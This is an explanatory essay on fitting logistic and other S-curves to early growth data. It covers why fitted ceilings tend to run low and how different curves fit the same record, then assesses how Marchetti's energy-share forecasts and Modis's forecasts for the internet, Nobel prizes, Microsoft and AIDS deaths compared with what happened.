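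Wagenvoort found that a β near 2/3 gave the best forecasts across 120 historical records of technology growth. If that holds more widely, the logistic curve is the wrong shape for adoption, and its forecasts would run low even without measurement errors. The finding may not apply to measures of performance, because a technology that improves exponentially until it meets a physical barrier would behave more like a high-β case.

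### Reading an early estimate as a lower bound

Because early estimates tend to be too low, it is sometimes reasonable to treat a fitted ceiling as the minimum that growth will reach. In Wagenvoort's tests at 5% of the ceiling, three quarters of the straight-line estimates were below 0.55 L, so treating them as minimums would have been right in most cases. Treating the direct least-squares estimates the same way would have been right in more than half of the cases but badly wrong in at least a quarter.

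Treating a fitted ceiling as a lower bound is safest when growth is still close to exponential, there is no reason to expect an abrupt stop, and the fitting method tends to underestimate the ceiling for the kind of data at hand. It also helps if past estimates for the same record have risen with each refit. Even then, the bound is less certain than the level that growth has already reached.

An estimate that someone has already corrected upwards is not a reliable lower bound. Modis's practice of keeping the highest ceiling removes some or all of the downward bias that would justify treating the estimate as one. Wagenvoort's more systematic method does the same. It simulates many records with the estimated growth rate and error size, finds the average factor by which fits to them miss the known ceiling, and divides the original estimate by that factor. For records that had reached 5% of the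 ceiling, this brought the median estimate close to the true value, with the middle half between about 0.6 L and 1.25 L. A corrected estimate may therefore be the better single forecast, but it is too high in a large share of cases to serve as a lower bound. The method also depends on simulating the right kind of errors, and it works less well when they are large. For solar power, Wagenvoort estimated errors about five times as large as in the main tests.

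A forecaster who wants a lower bound can calculate one by finding the lowest ceiling that the data don't rule out at a chosen confidence level. Like the fitted ceiling, this bound depends on the assumed curve and error model, but it has a stated chance of being too high if those assumptions hold. It doesn't indicate how far above the bound the true ceiling lies.

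## Does a good fit show that growth will follow that curve?

Most of the simulated records described so far came from a logistic curve, so the forecaster only had to estimate three numbers. With a real technology, nobody knows the shape of the curve in advance. Forecasters often choose a shape because it fits the past well, but shapes with very different ceilings can fit the same record equally well.

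### Three curves through the same record

The Gompertz curve is a common alternative to the logistic. Its growth equation is

dy/dt = k y ln(L/y).

In the Gompertz curve, the proportional growth rate falls by the same amount every time y doubles, even early on, whereas early logistic growth is almost exponential. The Gompertz curve reaches its inflection point at L/e, or about 37% of the ceiling, and then approaches the ceiling slowly. The Bass curve has its inflection point at a fraction 1/2 − p/(2q) of the market size, which is always below half if some people buy independently of others. Tsoularis (2001) reviews several more curves in *Analysis of Logistic Growth Models*. The curve that Ludwig von Bertalanffy proposed for the weight of fish inflects at 8/27 of the ceiling, or about 30%. Richards's curve, the generalized logistic with the exponent β, can inflect anywhere above 37%.

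Someone who believes growth has just begun to slow would forecast a ceiling of 2 times the present level with a logistic curve, 2.7 times with a Gompertz curve and 3.4 times with a von Bertalanffy curve.

Suppose a new product sells 10,000 units in its first year, 14,000 in its second and 18,000 in its third, and nobody buys it twice. The running totals are 10,000, 24,000 and 42,000. The logistic, Gompertz and Bass curves each have three adjustable parameters, so each can pass exactly through all three totals.

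| Curve | Fitted ceiling | Inflection point, years after launch | Forecast total after year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 63,000 | 2.4 | 55,000 |
| Gompertz | 113,000 | 3.0 | 60,000 |
| Bass | 150,000 | 4.2 | 63,000 |

All three curves fit the data perfectly, so we cannot use goodness of fit to choose between them. Yet the product has reached 67% of its market according to the logistic curve and 28% according to the Bass curve. The Bass curve has the highest ceiling because it attributes most of the first year's sales to independent buyers, which accounts for the fall in percentage growth without a nearby ceiling.

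Real data show similar differences. In *The Gompertz Curve*, Franses studied the number of cars in the Netherlands, which rose from 1.27 million in 1965 to 5.37 million in 1989. He tested how the proportional growth rate had declined, found the pattern consistent with a Gompertz curve, and estimated a ceiling of about 6.2 million cars. The same test favoured a logistic curve for tractors in Spain.

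A Gompertz curve drawn exactly through his car figures for 1965, 1977 and 1989 also gives a ceiling of 6.2 million, while a logistic curve through the same points gives 5.7 million. With only the figures for 1965, 1971 and 1977, the Gompertz ceiling would have been 5.3 million and the logistic ceiling 4.6 million. The number of cars passed 4.6 million in 1981 and 5.3 million in 1989. The Gompertz curve was the better choice, but its early ceiling was still too low.

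### Damping that leaves no early trace

Sandberg and colleagues describe an S-curve whose ceiling is impossible to find from early data, however good the data are. Its damping term stays at exactly 1 until growth reaches half the ceiling, then falls in a straight line to zero:

damping term = min(1, 2 − 2y/L).

Below L/2, growth is purely exponential. Two such curves that both start at 1 and double every year, with ceilings of 100 and 10,000, are identical for the first 5.6 years, until y reaches 50. You couldn't tell them apart from any number of error-free measurements from those years, whereas three would determine a logistic curve. A logistic fit to the error-free data would find no ceiling. If the data contained errors, the fit might return a ceiling, but only because of the errors.

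Even data that run up to the inflection point may not determine the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues plot four curves that are logistic up to this point and then slow at different rates. The curves' equations imply ceilings of 2, 1.67, 1.5 and 1.33 times the level at the inflection point. A forecaster who assumed symmetry would predict a ceiling of twice that level every time, which is right for the first curve and 50% too high for the last.

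Sandberg and colleagues regard functions with an abrupt change in the damping term as rough approximations to many real cases, though the change may seem artificial. They also simulated a contagion in which the divergence arises without being built into an equation. The population has two groups, one with 10% of the people and the other with 90%, each with its own level of immunity and incubation period. In one version, 30% of the small group and 80% of the large group are immune, and the incubation period is one day for both; a second version uses quite different values. The two infection curves are the same for 18 days, so any forecaster should have made the same forecast for both during that time, but then they diverge strongly.

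Enthusiasts usually buy a new product first, and if other people respond differently to price or advertising, early sales contain little information about them. The same problem can occur between regions. In Griliches's study of hybrid corn, a perfect record from Iowa would not have revealed Louisiana's much lower ceiling.

When a growth record contains too little information to determine a ceiling, fitting a logistic curve still produces one, because the assumed shape of the curve fills in what the data lack. Sandberg and colleagues call the result "spurious certainty".

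### Choosing a model by its fit

Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, tested whether forecasters can identify the right curve from the data. They collected 29 models that other researchers had recommended and divided them into three classes by when the inflection point occurs. They simulated data from known processes to check which models the evidence favoured. They found it easier to identify a class of plausible models than the single best one. Meade and Islam conclude, in a passage that Sandberg and colleagues quote, that "measures of fit alone give inadequate guidance for model identification".

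The usual measure of fit, r², depends only on how far the curve is from the observations, but the disagreement about the ceiling is about years without observations. Meade warns in his slides, *Applications of Diffusion Models in Telecommunications*, that the model that fits best does not necessarily forecast best.

Meade and Islam addressed this problem by judging models on their stability as well as their fit, using one-step-ahead forecasts, and combining the forecasts of the models that did well. The combined forecasts tended to be more accurate than the individual ones. Combining forecasts reduces the risk of relying on one badly chosen curve, but it can't correct an error that all the curves share, such as assuming that growth will slow gradually when it will stop abruptly.

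*Forecasting the Diffusion of Innovations* (Meade and Islam, 2001) adds that simpler diffusion models tend to forecast better than complex ones, and that short-term forecasts are a good indication of whether a model is appropriate. The first finding favours the logistic curve, although a model can forecast better than its rivals and still get the ceiling badly wrong. The short-term check would be useful for the product in the table, where the forecasts for year 4 range from 55,000 to 63,000. It would not help to choose between the two curves that are identical up to 50, because they give the same forecasts below that level.

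### Choices that change the answer

Forecasters who agree on a logistic curve must still decide whether to fit it to each year's figure or to the running total. For the product above, a logistic curve passes exactly through the yearly sales of 10,000, 14,000 and 18,000 and levels off at 28,000 a year, which implies that sales continue at that rate indefinitely. The curve through the running totals levels off at 63,000 units, which implies that sales eventually stop. The forecast for year 4 sales is about 21,000 from the first curve and about 12,500 from the second.

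Modis recommends fitting the curve to running totals for a product whose market will fill up, and to the raw figures for something permanent, such as the internet. The choice is clear for a product that nobody buys twice, but not for a company that may keep finding new things to sell, which is why his two forecasts for Microsoft differed so much.

Running totals also tend to fit better. They can't fall, and each one includes all the earlier figures, so a bad year hardly shows. Sandberg and colleagues note that running totals are nearly always easier to fit numerically. But an error in one year's figure carries over into every later total, and these correlated errors can make a fitted ceiling look too certain.

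The choice of years also affects the ceiling. The logistic curve through the Dutch car figures for 1965, 1977 and 1989 had a ceiling of 5.7 million. If we use 1977, 1983 and 1989 instead, the ceiling rises to 6.3 million, a larger change than switching from the logistic to the Gompertz curve produced. A forecaster could defend the longer period because it contains more of the curve, or the shorter one because it is less affected by conditions that may no longer apply.

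The forecaster must also choose the scale on which to measure errors. Ordinary least squares uses the original units, so a 10% error at a level of 100 counts 10,000 times as much as a 10% error at a level of 1. If the forecaster takes logarithms first, the two count equally. Suppose four yearly readings are 5, 10, 24 and 42. Least squares in the original units gives a logistic ceiling of about 75, and the curve passes close to the last two readings but misses the first by 14%. Least squares on the logarithms gives a ceiling of about 132, and the curve misses the first reading by only 3% and the middle two by 6 to 8%.

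Fitting a curve to the data in their original units is appropriate if the errors are about the same size throughout, and fitting it to their logarithms is appropriate if the errors are about the same percentage of each value. Forecasters often don't know which is true. The choice matters most for records that cover several orders of magnitude, such as the length of tasks that AI systems can complete.

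### Inflection points depend on the vertical axis

In von Bertalanffy's growth model, a fish's weight is proportional to the cube of its length. Its length grows more and more slowly from the start, but its weight grows faster and faster until it reaches 30% of its maximum, when the fish is two thirds of its full length. Whether a young fish's growth is slowing down or speeding up therefore depends on whether a biologist measures its length or its weight.

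Plotting on a logarithmic axis can also remove an inflection point. A logistic curve plotted this way flattens along its whole length, because its proportional growth rate falls from the start.

Rescaling can remove the ceiling. Suppose a factory halves its share of defective parts each year. The share of sound parts goes from 90% to 95%, 97.5% and 98.75%, and can never exceed 100%. But the number of parts per defect goes from 10 to 20, 40 and 80, and has no upper limit as long as the halving continues.

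The share of users is a natural scale for adoption. Measures of performance often have several reasonable scales, so a technology may have passed its inflection point on one scale but not on another. Anyone who uses the inflection point to forecast a ceiling must therefore justify the choice of scale as well as the choice of curve.

### A second curve on top of the first

Growth can also continue past a correctly estimated ceiling if something new raises it. A simple model adds two logistic curves:

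y(t) = L₁ / (1 + exp(−k₁(t − t₁))) + L₂ / (1 + exp(−k₂(t − t₂))).

When one logistic curve follows another, their combined ceiling is the sum of the two ceilings, L₁ + L₂. Modis describes products and technologies as often following one another like this, and suggests that a new process should ideally be 3% complete when the old one is about 90% complete. Suppose two curves follow this timing, each with a ceiling of 100 and the same growth rate. When the first curve is at 50, the second contributes only about 0.3. A forecaster who estimated the first ceiling perfectly at that point would predict 100, but the combined total would eventually approach 200.

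In practice, measurement errors would hide a contribution of 0.3. If the second curve depends on an invention that nobody has made yet, there is nothing to detect. Meade's slides show subscribers to three generations of mobile phones in Austria, the last of which used the GSM standard. Early figures for the first generation could have helped to forecast its peak, but not how many people would later subscribe to GSM. Whether a forecast is wrong depends on what y measures, since a ceiling for one type of phone may be accurate even if the total number of mobile subscribers goes far beyond it.

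Modis has a partial answer to this objection. When marketers asked him what would happen if a competitor launched a powerful new product, he asked how often that had happened during the period covered by the data. If the answer was "many times", he argued, the curve already reflected such launches. His argument is reasonable for events that recur at a steady rate within the same market, but a product that creates a new market changes the ceiling. Modis allows for this by treating a company that changes enough as a different "species", to which the old forecast no longer applies, but nobody can be sure in advance which changes will be large enough.

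The first curve's data don't show that a second curve will come, either. Growth may simply stop at the first ceiling.

### When a mechanism justifies the curve

The best defence of a logistic forecast is a reason to expect logistic growth. Modis usually tests whether something is multiplying in a limited niche, but he also accepts a good fit as evidence if the data cover a large section of the curve. He reasons that whatever looks like logistic growth must be logistic growth. That argument is weak for early data, which Gompertz, Bass and many other curves may fit just as well.

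A limited niche isn't enough to justify the logistic curve either, because every S-curve has a limit. Tsoularis describes a derivation by the mathematician Alfred Lotka that helps explain why the logistic appears so often. Lotka assumed only that the growth rate depends on population size and is zero when the population is zero. He wrote this dependence as a power series around zero, kept the first two terms and obtained the logistic equation. The logistic is therefore a natural approximation for many kinds of growth while they are small. But the terms Lotka dropped can become important at larger sizes, and they may determine where growth stops.

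To justify the logistic curve all the way to its ceiling, a forecaster needs to know that the proportional growth rate falls in a straight line as y rises. In a contagion, this happens only if people mix at random and are all about equally likely to catch the disease and pass it on. Sandberg and colleagues' two-group population breaks that condition. Knowing only that growth is symmetric helps less, because the forecaster has to wait for the inflection point and then double the level there to find the ceiling.

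The forecaster also needs a way to estimate the ceiling without the growth record, and a reason to think the ceiling will stay fixed. Yeast in a closed flask may meet both requirements, because an experimenter can measure the food supply and add no more. For an epidemic, Sandberg and colleagues give a standard formula for herd immunity, the point at which enough people are immune for an outbreak to begin dying down. In a population of P people who mix at random, this happens after P(1 − 1/R₀) infections, where R₀ is the number of people each infected person would infect if nobody were immune. That is 33% of the population if R₀ is 1.5 and 67% if R₀ is 3. Early in an outbreak of a new disease, researchers may not know R₀ well enough to choose between these two values.

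## How did Marchetti's energy forecasts turn out?

Market shares have a known ceiling of 100%, so Cesare Marchetti's forecasts of the world's energy mix didn't depend on estimating L from early data. They were still far off. He expected natural gas to supply about half of the world's energy in 2000 and coal about a tenth, but each supplied roughly a quarter.

Marchetti set out the approach in *Primary Energy Substitution Models* (1975) at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research centre near Vienna. The 1979 report he wrote there with Nebojsa Nakicenovic explains the method. In *Toward a New Energy History* (2023), historians Gross and Needham call Marchetti's graph of successive fuels "one of the most iconic pictures in energy history" and note that its smooth transitions leave no room for politics.

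### How the model divides the market

Marchetti and Nakicenovic treated wood, coal, oil, gas and nuclear power as technologies competing for a single market. The Fisher-Pry model covers only two competitors, so they extended it. In their version, a source's share f grows along a logistic curve, passes through a period of saturation and then declines along another logistic curve. Growth and decline both appear as straight lines after the Fisher-Pry transform. The method has four steps:

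1. Fit a straight line to each source that is clearly growing or declining.
2. Find the oldest source that is still gaining share. This is the saturating source, and it receives whatever the others leave, which is 100% minus the sum of their shares.
3. As newer sources grow, this remainder peaks and starts to fall. When its fall comes closest to a straight line, extend that line and let the source follow it from then on.
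4. Treat the next-oldest source as the saturating one and repeat.

Worldwide, a new energy source took about 100 years to go from 1% to 50% of the market, so its growth rate k was about 0.046 per year. Suppose coal has 30% of the market and is declining at this rate, gas has 20% and is growing at the same rate, and oil is the saturating source with 50%. Forty years later, coal has 6%, gas has 61% and oil has 33%. Oil loses share because gas is on a rising line and the shares must add up to 100%, even if nothing in oil's own record points to a decline.

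Once a source is in decline, the model fixes its rate of decline, regardless of how newer sources grow. Marchetti and Nakicenovic compared a slow and a fast scenario for nuclear power and found that the choice made no difference to coal. They called this result "very refreshing, if unexpected", but they had built it into the model as an assumption.

The model can't predict when a new source will appear, and early data don't show how fast it will grow. Nuclear power had only about 2% of the market in 1977, so Marchetti and Nakicenovic estimated its future share from plants planned or under construction. Those plants implied a share of 5 to 10% by 1990. To allow for delays, they assumed 6% by 2000, with 10% as the fast scenario. They also added a hypothetical solar or fusion source, "Solfus", which would enter the market in 2000 and grow as fast as nuclear power.

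### How well it fitted the past

The world data ran from 1860 to 1974, and Marchetti and Nakicenovic wrote that the fit "appears perfect". Coal, oil and gas had gained share at almost the same rate. Wars and depressions had pushed the shares off their lines only temporarily, and the two researchers concluded, "It is as though the system had a schedule, a will, and a clock." In the United States, for example, oil rose well above its line around the Depression and was back on it by 1940, after what they counted as 20 years.

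They also tested the method on a short record, using only data from 1900 to 1920 to project the shares to 1970. The largest error they reported was about 7 percentage points, for gas. That is impressive for a 50-year forecast, especially as gas had only 2% of the market in 1920.

The test was less demanding than a true forecast, though. Marchetti and Nakicenovic knew the whole record when they designed the model, and they chose some of its rules because those rules worked on a few cases. They also reported results for the world from only one starting date, 1920. A rolling test, which repeats the forecast from many past dates, would have shown whether that date was a lucky choice.

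The data they fitted also contained a warning. Modis (2024), in *Forecasting the Mix of World Energy Needs by mid-21st Century*, re-examined the graph and found that coal and gas had begun to deviate from their lines in the mid-1960s. On a chart covering more than a century, a decade-long deviation is easy to mistake for another temporary one.

### Forecast and recorded shares

A fair comparison has to count wood and electricity the way the 1979 report did. Marchetti and Nakicenovic included wood, left out hydropower, and converted nuclear electricity into the heat needed to generate it, at an efficiency of 33%. They had no figures for wood after 1950 and assumed that its use was small by then. *A Contribution to the Methodology of Long-Term Energy Scenarios* (Alba and Rech, 2002) suggests that it was not small. In its long series, biomass, which is mostly wood, supplied 23% of the world's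 energy in 1950 and 11% in 1997.

The table therefore gives the 1997 shares both with and without biomass, calculated from Alba and Rech's figures. Their nuclear figure implies a conversion rate close to 33%. The 2025 shares are based on the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). DB2 (2026) quotes its amounts for each fossil fuel on an investors' forum, and DieselNet's *Energy Institute releases 2026 Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) gives the nuclear share. All the recorded shares leave out hydropower, wind, solar and geothermal energy.

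The forecasts of coal, oil and gas for 2000 come from *Energy scenarios* (Devezas, LePoire and colleagues, 2008), which attributes them to Marchetti. The nuclear forecast of 6% comes from the 1979 report. Marchetti and Nakicenovic showed later years only in charts, so the forecasts for 2025 are a rough extension, with each line continuing at 0.046 per year, Solfus starting at 1% in 2000 and gas making up the remainder.

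| Source | Forecast for 2000 | Recorded 1997, with biomass | Recorded 1997, without biomass | Forecast extended to 2025 | Recorded 2025, without biomass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 10% | 24% | 28% | 3% | 30% |
| Oil | 25% | 37% | 42% | 10% | 37% |
| Gas | 52% | 21% | 23% | 67% | 27% |
| Nuclear | 6% | 7% | 8% | 17% | 6% |

Gas reached less than half its forecast share, while coal's share was more than twice its forecast. The gap had widened by 2025, when coal's share was about ten times its value on the extended forecast line.

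The forecast would still be wrong under different accounting. All four sources in the table are counted as heat, so their relative sizes don't depend on how statisticians convert electricity from water, wind and sunlight. The conversion method does affect the world total. The Encyclopédie de l'énergie compares two totals for 2000, 9,242 and 10,714 million tonnes of oil equivalent, and attributes the gap largely to different conversions. Our World in Data (2026) explains that the substitution method, which adjusts for the fuel that a conventional power station would have wasted as heat, raises the share of renewables. Counting each unit of hydro, wind and solar electricity as three units of fuel would lower the share of gas in the 2025 total from 25% to about 22%, even further from the forecast.

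The most accurate forecast was for nuclear power in 2000, and it was based on construction plans and a guess about delays rather than a fitted curve. It would not have stayed accurate for long, because the model implied that nuclear power's share would nearly triple between 2000 and 2025. According to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source* (2026), the growth of nuclear power stalled after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. Its share has since slipped instead of rising as the model implied.

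Marchetti and Nakicenovic were also broadly right that solar energy would play a negligible role for most of the following 50 years. It supplied 1.7% of the world's energy in 2025. Modis gives Marchetti some credit for a later version of the graph, from 1987, in which Solfus (solar and fusion combined) reaches 1% in the mid-2020s. However, fusion still supplies nothing, and solar power is growing faster than the model predicts. Solar output grew by 30% in 2025, while a new source's share in the model grows by less than 5% a year.

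The forecasts for single countries were more extreme. Marchetti and Nakicenovic fitted some of them to only 15 years of data. They predicted that oil would be phased out around 1990 in Belgium and the Netherlands and would almost disappear from West Germany by 2000. They asked what cars would then run on, and suggested methanol or hydrogen. They considered that they might have overestimated the growth of gas in Belgium, but calculated that slower growth would delay the end of oil there by only a few years. Cars in all three countries went on using petrol and diesel. Alba and Rech found that the model's predictions had rarely come true, particularly for individual countries.

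### Why the forecasts failed

The model's ceiling of 100% was correct, but Marchetti and Nakicenovic wrongly assumed that each substitution would run to completion at a constant rate and that the next source would arrive on schedule. This mistake differs from that of fits to early data, which tend to underestimate the ceiling. More precise data on market shares could have exposed the deviations from the model sooner, but could not have shown whether they would last.

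With biomass included, gas's share in 1997 was 31 percentage points below its forecast for 2000. Coal was 14 points above its forecast and oil was 12 points above, which made up most of the difference. Biomass accounted for most of the rest.

Coal shows most clearly why a falling share need not fall to zero. Its share dropped from 44% in 1950 to 24% in 1997, but Alba and Rech's figures show that the amount burned more than doubled. They criticize Marchetti for looking only at shares. Coal, oil and gas use all reached new records in 2025, according to Dalrymple (2026).

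A new source may also suit only part of the market. Modis points out that Fisher and Pry had warned of "locked" market segments that could stop a substitution before it was complete. Transport was probably one such segment, since gas could replace oil in heating much more easily than in cars. Early on, a partial substitution can look just like a complete one.

Coal and oil may still lose share, because a substitution that has stalled for decades may start again, perhaps with a different competitor.

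### Smil's criticism

Vaclav Smil, an energy researcher known to be sceptical of long-range forecasts, published an influential criticism of Marchetti's work in 2000. Devezas and colleagues quote his main conclusion, that after 1973 the world moved from "a regime of energy substitution to one of largely stable energy shares". Smil argued that Marchetti was wrong to think nothing could influence the system's dynamics. He pointed to the revival of coal, the troubles of nuclear power, the collapse of the Soviet Union, the end of Japan's boom and the growing efficiency of China's economy. A model based only on past market shares can't predict any of these developments.

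Modis credits Stewart with noticing the change in a 1989 article, more than ten years before Smil. Smil also noted that many well-known forecasts of total American energy use in 2000, published between 1960 and 1979, were at least 40 to 50% too high. Marchetti's method therefore failed in a field where other methods also did badly, although those forecasts were of a different quantity.

### Attempts to repair the model

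Devezas and colleagues accept that the recorded shares deviate astonishingly from Marchetti's lines, but argue that substitution continued in another form. They first combine oil and gas into one source, because companies find, extract and transport them in similar ways. They then count energy efficiency as a competing source. For example, if the economy produces 1.5 times as much per unit of energy as in the starting year, they divide a fuel's 45% share by 1.5, which leaves 30%, and credit the other 15 percentage points to efficiency. With these changes, the logistic pattern appears to continue.

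Efficiency did improve and reduce the need for fuel, but this method produces a substitution even if the fuels' actual shares never change. If those shares stay flat while efficiency improves by 2% a year, efficiency will have "captured" about a third of the market after 20 years. The flat shares, which contradicted the original model, therefore count as support for the revised one.

The adjustment also has a large effect on forecasts. In a separate statistical extrapolation, Devezas and colleagues projected that nuclear and renewable energy would make up 60% of the energy mix in 2100. When they corrected the same data for efficiency, the projected date moved to 2040.

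Modis, who had published updates of Marchetti's graph, now describes the original model as "unquestionably no longer valid". To repair it, he combines oil with coal instead of gas, on the grounds that both are heavily polluting, and begins in 1965. He writes that he looked for combinations that would yield straight lines. Six sources can be paired in 15 ways, and the starting year can also be varied, so it is not surprising that one pairing gives a reasonably straight graph. Devezas and colleagues also found a regular pattern, with a different pairing.

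### Is the defence testable?

Defenders of logistic forecasts often attribute deviations to politics. Modis writes that wars, major breakthroughs and ill-conceived government decisions can push growth off its curve, and that the effects of such decisions are usually short-lived. This is hard to reconcile with the original case for the model, in which Marchetti and Nakicenovic argued that political upheavals had barely affected substitution for a century and that the oil price rises after 1973 did not seem large enough to change its rate.

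Modis also sets a stricter condition, that logistic growth continues under "natural conditions", which include every kind of event in the fitted period, and that only something never seen before could break the pattern. The years from 1860 to 1974 included two world wars, a depression and several large changes in energy prices, so by this standard later wars and oil shocks don't excuse the failure. If coal and gas began to deviate in the mid-1960s, neither the 1973 oil shock nor Chernobyl can have started the deviation, although a defender could argue that Chernobyl was something new.

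The remaining defence is that the shares will eventually return to their fitted lines. Modis recalls that proponents dismissed the deviations as "to be soon reabsorbed", and IIASA researchers were still presenting the old model in 2002. No observation can refute a predicted return that has no deadline. The American oil example suggests a deadline of about 20 years, and the deviations in coal and gas have lasted roughly three times as long.

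The 1979 forecasts were testable, and they failed. Forecasts can't be tested if their defenders may wait indefinitely, regroup the fuels or add new kinds of source after the fact. The looser claim that new energy sources tend to displace old ones over many decades may still be true, but it doesn't specify what share of the market a source will have or when.

Both repaired versions contain testable predictions. Devezas and colleagues say that the pattern will continue if a new source, such as a mix of renewables and nuclear power, reaches about 30% of the market around 2050. Modis expects coal and oil together to fall to 30% by then. Using data that ended in 2020, when the pandemic had reduced demand, he also forecast that they would supply 332 exajoules in 2025. The recorded figure was 367 exajoules, about 11% higher.

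## How did Modis's forecasts turn out?

Modis, who regards logistic growth in a limited niche as a natural law, has made many forecasts besides the one for coal and oil. In 2007, he estimated that he had fitted two or three logistic curves a day for 22 years, or 15,000 to 20,000 in all. Several of his forecasts are now old enough to check. Those for internet use and Microsoft were far too low. The one for American Nobel laureates was too low by an amount he considers acceptable, and one for AIDS deaths was right.

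### Internet use

Modis (2005), in *The end of the internet rush*, found that the spread of the internet was slowing everywhere, with 68% of people online in the US, 45% in Europe and 8% in the rest of the world. He concluded that the boom was over and that significant growth in the rest of the world was "a couple of decades" away. In his 2012 chapter on the Singularity, he repeated the argument and gave a ceiling for each region.

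| Region | Online in the 2005 article | Ceiling in the 2012 chapter | Recorded later |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 68% | 72% | 81% (2012) |
| Europe | 45% | about 67% (EU only) | 88 to 93% (2025) |
| Rest of the world | 8% | 33%, within ten years | at least 73% (2026) |

The recorded figures come from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies. The technology blog Asymco quotes the American one. ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025) gives the range for Europe, and the same range also covers the Americas and the former Soviet states. The last figure is calculated from ITU's (2026) estimate that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world, are online. Even if all of the roughly 800 million people in the US and the EU are online, about 73% of everyone else must be too.

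The 33% ceiling is now too low for every region that ITU reports, including Africa, where 36% of people were online in 2025. It still holds only for low-income countries as a group, where 32% were online.

Differences in definition may explain part of the gap for the US. Our World in Data's *share of individuals using the internet* (2026) explains that ITU counts anyone who has used the internet in the past three months, from any place and on any device. Modis's figures may rest on a narrower count, but no plausible difference in definition could account for the gap between 33% and 73%.

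Modis's forecast was already failing when he restated it in 2012. His chapter from that year puts the share of people online in the rest of the world at 18%, more than double the 8% of 2005, although he had expected no significant growth there for decades. He also claimed that the number of users had stopped growing, but according to the ITU it rose from about 1 billion in 2005 to 2.5 billion at the end of 2012. Weighted by population, his three ceilings imply that about 37% of the world would eventually be online, and the share had already reached 35%.

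Modis expected the ceiling for poorer countries to be temporary. He predicted about a decade of slow growth while they built infrastructure and improved education, followed by a new S-curve. If growth had paused and then resumed, he could have claimed that the first curve was right up to the pause. However, ABC Color's *La tasa de personas conectadas a internet en el mundo supera por* (2026) reports ITU figures of 15% in 2005, 25% in 2009 and 50% in 2019. Growth averaged about 2.5 percentage points a year in both periods, with no sign of a lull, and about 4 points a year from 2019 to 2025.

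Others noticed a slowdown in 2005 too. According to RCPmag's *Ipsos Global Internet Growth Slowed in 2005* (2006), the polling firm Ipsos found that the world's online population grew by 5% in 2005, after growing by 20% in 2004. Horrigan (2005), in *Broadband Adoption in the United States*, reported that 53% of Americans with internet at home had a fast connection, only slightly more than the 50% five months earlier. Ipsos surveyed only 12 large markets and Horrigan only the United States, so their results are little evidence about countries where the internet had hardly arrived.

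Modis's "rest of the world" had a similar problem. It combined Japan, South Korea and Australia, where he thought internet use was close to its maximum, with China, India and Africa, where it had barely begun. In a combined total, a slowdown in the first group can look like an approaching ceiling for both. This and the low-ceiling bias may be why the fitted ceiling was so low.

Asymco used the same kind of curve and made smaller errors than Modis. It fitted a logistic with a ceiling of 100% to data on world internet use up to 2012, and forecast an inflection point in 2016 and saturation between 2030 and 2035. The share passed 50% three years later than this curve implies, and the recorded share for 2026 is 76%, compared with roughly 85% on the curve. Asymco based its ceiling on the number of people in the world, whereas Modis inferred his from a slowdown.

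### American Nobel laureates

In 1988, Modis fitted a logistic curve to the running total of Nobel Prizes won by Americans from 1901 to 1987. Zhang, Golden and Wasil (2024), in *Statistical Framework*, describe the fit as excellent. The curve implied that Americans would win fewer prizes in future and have about 235 by the end of 2002, but they had 270.

Golden and Zantek had pointed out the error in 2004. They refitted the logistic curve by least squares and started the search from several different values to check the solution. They concluded that Modis's model had predicted too few American prizes.

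Modis replied in 2007 that he had "simply been unlucky". He put his error at 18% after ten years, which was within the range he would expect 95% of the time if each data point is uncertain by 10%. (The figures of 235 and 270 give an error of 13%, so he was evidently scoring a different version of the forecast.) A single error of 18% can't discredit his method, because his tables allow for 20%.

But the tables give the expected error in the ceiling, while the 18% is the error after ten years. If Americans keep winning prizes faster than the curve predicts, the error will keep growing. A running total also makes the forecast look better than it was, because it includes all the prizes Modis already knew about. The 35 prizes he failed to forecast all came in the 15 years after his data ended. For example, if Americans had won 200 prizes by 1987, he would have predicted 35 more, and they would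 have won 70.

Later data show no sign of the expected decline. Zhang and colleagues found that North America's share of all the science and economics prizes awarded since 1901 was still rising in 2022. In 2011, Modis replaced his single logistic curve with two linked growth equations, one for Americans and one for everyone else, and concluded that Americans would win about half of all future prizes. That would mean the American total has no ceiling for as long as the prizes continue. This is hard to reconcile with his 2007 claim that the miss involved "no violation of the natural law".

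### Microsoft and Windows

Modis fitted two curves to Microsoft's revenue and preferred the one based on the running total. He thought that the company's niche "could well be half full" in 2007. If so, Microsoft would earn as much in the rest of its life as it had since its founding. Because a logistic curve is symmetric, its quarterly revenue, corrected for inflation, would peak around 2007 and then decline.

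Microsoft reported revenue of about $51 billion for the financial year to June 2007 and $282 billion for the year to June 2025. American consumer prices rose by a little over half in between, so revenue after inflation was about three and a half times as high. On a logistic life cycle, revenue is proportional to f(1 − f), where f is the fraction of the niche already filled, and it peaks when f is one half. Revenue could only have reached three and a half times its 2007 level if f was no more than about 8% in 2007. If Microsoft has been following a logistic curve, its ceiling is therefore at least six times as high as Modis's half-full niche implies.

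The fit he rejected, in which quarterly revenue levels off, came closer because it at least did not predict a decline.

Modis makes an exception for a company that changes into a new "species", and Microsoft's move into renting out computing power over the internet might count as such a change. But most companies enter a new business at some point.

In 2012, Modis made a separate forecast for Microsoft's Windows operating system, based on the time between releases. He argued that versions of a product last longest when the underlying technology is halfway to its ceiling, and that each later version lasts less time. Windows XP had lasted longest, so he placed it at the midpoint. Its successors, Vista and Windows 7, had lasted or would last little more than half as long, so he concluded that the technology was about 70 to 80% exhausted and would reach its end by the late 2020s. By this reasoning,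 later versions should have lasted even less time, but Windows 10 remained the newest version from 2015 to 2021, about a year longer than XP had. This removes the reason for placing the midpoint at XP, though it doesn't show how far Windows can still develop.

### AIDS deaths

Modis's best forecast was for AIDS deaths in the United States. Using data up to 1988, he fitted a logistic curve to these deaths as a share of all deaths. The curve nearly reached its ceiling of 2.3% by 1994. Other forecasts at the time ranged, in his words, "from pessimistic to catastrophic". The actual share levelled off at about 2.3% around 1995, then fell as better drugs became available.

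Modis published this forecast years before the outcome, and it was right when many others were much too high. There was also good reason to expect an S-curve, because the epidemic was spreading among a limited number of people at high risk. However, the share stayed near its ceiling only briefly before treatment improved, so nobody can tell whether it would have remained there. A curve fitted to the figures as statisticians later revised them might also have given a different ceiling.

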